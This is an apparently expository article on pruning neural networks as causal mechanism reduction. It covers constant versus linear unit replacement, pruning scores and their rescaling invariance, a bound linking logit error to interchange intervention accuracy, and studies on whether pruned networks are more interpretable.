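On three typical inputs, H1 is 3, 5 and 7, while H2 is 3, 4 and 5. If we replace H2 with its average, 4, it always contributes 3 × 4 = 12 to Z. We can add this to the bias (the constant term) and delete the unit:

Z = 2·H1 + 13

We could also notice that H2 equals 0.5·H1 + 1.5 on all three inputs. Substituting this changes both the weight and the bias:

Z = 3.5·H1 + 5.5

Both steps of algebra are exact, so the smaller network computes what the original would compute with H2's mechanism replaced. Any error comes from the replacement.

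| Run | H1 | H2 | Original Z | H2 constant | H2 linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 3 | 3 | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Second input | 5 | 4 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Third input | 7 | 5 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| First input, with the third's H1 | 7 | 3 | 24 | 27 | 30 |

The linear replacement has no error on ordinary inputs but the largest error after the swap. H1 and H2 are in the same layer, so neither causes the other. They rise and fall together only because they depend on the same inputs. The linear replacement turns this correlation into a causal link, so changing H1 now changes H2. The constant replacement is off by 3 on the first input with and without the swap.

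### Choosing the units

Ideally, we would choose the units whose replacement changes the fewest outputs under interchange interventions. There are far too many combinations to test, so Asiaee estimates how much each replacement would raise the network's loss on a sample of training data. If a is a unit's activation on one example and c is the constant that replaces it, the estimated replacement risk is

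risk(c) = average of [ g·(c − a) + ½·h·(c − a)² ]

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to the activation, and h is its curvature, meaning how quickly that slope changes. The best constant is

c = Σ(h·a)/Σh − Σg/Σh

and the unit's score is the risk at this value. For example, suppose a unit has activations of 2 and 6 on two examples, with curvatures of 3 and 1 and no slope. The best constant is (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/4 = 3, which is closer to the activation on the more sensitive example. The risk is 3, whereas the plain average of 4 would give a risk of 4.

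Several known pruning scores are special cases:

- *Variance.* If the slopes are all zero and the curvature is the same everywhere, the best constant is the average activation, and the score is proportional to the activation's variance. This gives the method of Berisha and colleagues, which removes the neurons whose activations vary least and adds their average contribution to the next bias.
- *Logit distortion.* We can measure the squared change in the logits instead of the change in the loss. In the last hidden layer, the score is then exactly the variance times the sum of the squared outgoing weights. This is the score Asiaee recommends, and it requires no labels.
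- *Output size.* If we replace an attention head with zero instead of its average, the same assumptions as for variance give a score proportional to the average squared size of the head's output. Asiaee derives this but doesn't use it in the main experiments.

To remove many units, the method adds up their individual scores, which assumes that the units don't interact, but they often do. For example, if two units always have the same activation but opposite outgoing weights, removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both doesn't. Asiaee measured these interactions in a convolutional image classifier and found them substantial.

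### Rescaling a unit

If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of a unit that replaces negative values with zero by 3, and divide its outgoing weights by 3, its activations triple but the network computes the same function. A pruning score should not depend on this choice of scale.

A unit with variance 4 and a squared outgoing weight of 0.25 has a logit-distortion score of 4 × 0.25 = 1. If we multiply the unit's activation by 3 and divide its outgoing weight by 3, the variance becomes 36 and the squared weight becomes 0.25/9, so the score is still 1. If another unit has variance 9, variance-based pruning removes this unit before the rescaling but the other unit after it.

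Before Asiaee's paper, *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that ignores scale. It is based on the product of the weights along each path through the network, which rescaling doesn't change.

Asiaee tested the difference by rescaling units at random and pruning again, then dividing the number of units kept both times by the number kept at least once. For variance-based pruning, this ratio was as low as 0.35, about what two random halves of a layer would give. Pruning by the logit-distortion score kept exactly the same units, a ratio of 1.0.

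The choice of which units to keep affected how faithful the smaller network was. Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 units in the last hidden layer of a network that classified handwritten digits. After the units were rescaled by factors from 0.01 to 100, IIA was 78% when the units to keep were chosen by logit-distortion score, 59% by variance and 55% at random. But networks aren't normally trained with such arbitrary scales, and without the rescaling, logit distortion and variance gave 78.2% and 77.6%, which is not a significant difference.

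### From output distortion to IIA

Asiaee also proves a bound that links the size of the errors in the logits to IIA. Let D be the average squared distance between the two networks' logits under the interventions we test. Let the margin be the gap between the original network's highest logit and its second highest. If the margin is always at least γ, then

IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ²

With D = 0.01 and γ = 1, IIA is at least 0.96. The prediction changes only if the errors close the gap of 1, which requires at least one logit to move by 0.5 or more. The squared distance is then at least 0.25. Since it averages 0.01, this can happen in at most 4% of cases.

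The bound is somewhat loose. If only one logit moved, it would have to move by the full 1. The smallest change that closes the gap lowers one logit by 0.5 and raises the other by 0.5, a squared distance of 0.5. The same argument therefore guarantees 0.98 in this example.

Asiaee's bound says nothing once D reaches γ²/4, because the guaranteed IIA is then zero. It also says nothing if the margin can be arbitrarily small, which is likely when we combine activations from two different images. A more general version allows for some small margins:

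IIA ≥ 1 − (share of swaps with a margin of at most 2ε) − D/ε²

We can choose any positive ε. For example, if 5% of swaps have a margin of 1 or less and D is 0.01, setting ε to 0.5 guarantees an IIA of at least 0.91.

### Accuracy and IIA after pruning

On handwritten digits, the smaller networks were about 98% accurate whether they kept 384 or 256 of the 512 units. But IIA with the logit-distortion score fell from 95% with 384 units to 78% with 256, measured on swaps that each took about half of the retained activations from a second image. Measuring only accuracy would have missed that the 256-unit network disagreed with the original on more than a fifth of these swaps.

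The IIA is probably lower because a mixture of two digits makes the original network's prediction less certain, so an error that is harmless on a clear image can change the prediction. The swaps didn't necessarily expose a different mechanism, since replacing units in the last hidden layer with constants causes the same error in the logits whatever we do to the retained units. In the table above, for example, the constant version was off by 3 both times.

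The convolutional classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Asiaee kept 128 of the 256 units in its last hidden layer.

| Replacement | IIA |
|---|---|
| Constants, with all units removed at once | 58% |
| Constants, with new scores calculated halfway through | 61% |
| Linear functions of retained units | 26% |

The two versions with constants used the task-loss score. Recalculating the scores helped because the first removals changed how much the remaining units mattered. Linear replacement did much worse, and its IIA was the same whether each linear function used randomly chosen retained units or the ones that correlated best with the removed unit. We would expect this if linear replacements create causal links that the network doesn't have.

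However, when Asiaee kept only 64 of the digit network's 512 units, linear replacement gave accuracy and IIA 5 to 6 points higher than replacement with constants. But it also moved the output probabilities much further from those of the original network.

The results for DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, show that accuracy after fine-tuning is a poor measure of how well the removed units were chosen. The original model's accuracy was 84.62%. After fine-tuning, every pruned version was within 0.7 points of this, including one from which Asiaee had removed units at random.

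Other studies have found that retraining can hide severe damage from pruning. Berisha and colleagues removed half of the MLP neurons from a larger version, DeiT-Small, which had an accuracy of 79.7%. Accuracy fell to 64.4% when they pruned by variance and to 4.1% when they pruned the neurons with the smallest weights. After ten passes of distillation from the original network, the two pruned networks reached 78.6% and 76.6%, respectively.

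Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested the assumption behind many pruning scores, that the best parts to remove are those whose removal raises the loss least. In experiments with about 37,000 models, very small networks were the only ones where the loss just after pruning predicted performance after retraining. In VGG19, a standard image network, 71% of random pruning choices gave higher accuracy after retraining than the choice with the lowest loss just after pruning.

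We therefore can't tell from task accuracy after fine-tuning whether the original mechanism survived. Asiaee didn't measure IIA on DeiT-Tiny, so the pruned networks may have kept the original mechanism or learned new ones. Fine-tuning can also undo an existing match, as with distilled students, so we would have to test the pruned network again afterwards.

General measures of quality can also mislead when a pruned network hasn't been retrained. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 in twelve ways and tested it on indirect object identification. Removing the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest incoming weights left all 26 attention heads of the known circuit in place. But the name mover heads now attended mostly to the wrong name, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%.

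This model had a perplexity of 75 on simple stories, compared with 140 for a model with 30% of its attention heads removed at random. But the second model identified the right name more often, with an accuracy of 36.4%, so perplexity ranked the two models in the wrong order for this task. Perplexity still showed some of the damage, since the original model's was 11.5, and a simple accuracy test on the task would have revealed the failure.

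### What a fixed alignment rules out

With an unrestricted alignment map, a network can match almost any algorithm that solves its task. Causal mechanism reduction avoids this by fixing the map in advance. Each retained unit maps to itself, with the same values, and the map ignores the removed units. Setting a retained unit to 5 in the small network therefore corresponds to setting the same unit to 5 in the large one. Because the map isn't trained, it can't learn the answers. The high-level model also comes from the network itself, so researchers can't propose an unrelated algorithm and then search for coordinates that make it fit.

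The remaining choices are which units to keep and how many. Keeping all of them gives an IIA of 100% but explains nothing, so the score means little unless we also know the size of the reduced model.

A fixed alignment is also limiting when a network stores a variable as the sum of two neurons, because the reduced model can't have a single variable for that sum and would normally have to keep both neurons. This limitation led researchers to rotate the coordinates.

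The tests also never intervene on the removed units, because they have no counterpart in the small network. Suppose a unit is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 0.001, so it is an obvious candidate for removal unless its outgoing weights are large. Replacing it with its average would barely affect an IIA calculated over typical inputs, even if the rare input was the one we cared about. A high IIA therefore supports the reduced model for common cases more than for rare ones.

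### Is a pruned network easier to understand?

The reduced digit network is an explicit causal model, but it still has 784 inputs, 512 units in its first hidden layer and 256 in its second. The method shows which units we can remove, but not what the remaining units represent.

Asiaee also trained a small network to compute "(x1 and x2) xor (x3 or x4)". Keeping 32 of the 64 units in the last hidden layer gave an accuracy of 100% and an IIA of 93%. This IIA compares the pruned network with the original, not with the formula, so it doesn't test whether any unit or group of units stands for "x1 and x2".

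Earlier research on image networks gives little reason to expect pruning alone to make a network easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, counted the units in ResNet-50 that respond to a concept people recognise, such as a particular object or texture. The number stayed about the same until they had removed more than 80% of the weights, then fell along with accuracy. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) instead measured how similar the images that activate a unit are, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between this measure and the amount of pruning.

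*Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out that circuits from real models are often too large to test exhaustively. A computer can easily check all 4,096 subsets of a 12-component circuit, but a circuit with 256 components has about 10⁷⁷ subsets.

The best evidence that a small network can be readable comes from models trained to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. They pruned the models separately for each of 20 simple tasks, holding the removed parts at their average activations. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string had 12 components and 9 connections.

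Even then, interpreting each of three circuits took a researcher roughly a day, and Gao and colleagues had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. They also caution that size is only a proxy for interpretability, and that training sparse models is very inefficient.

One of the circuits determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.
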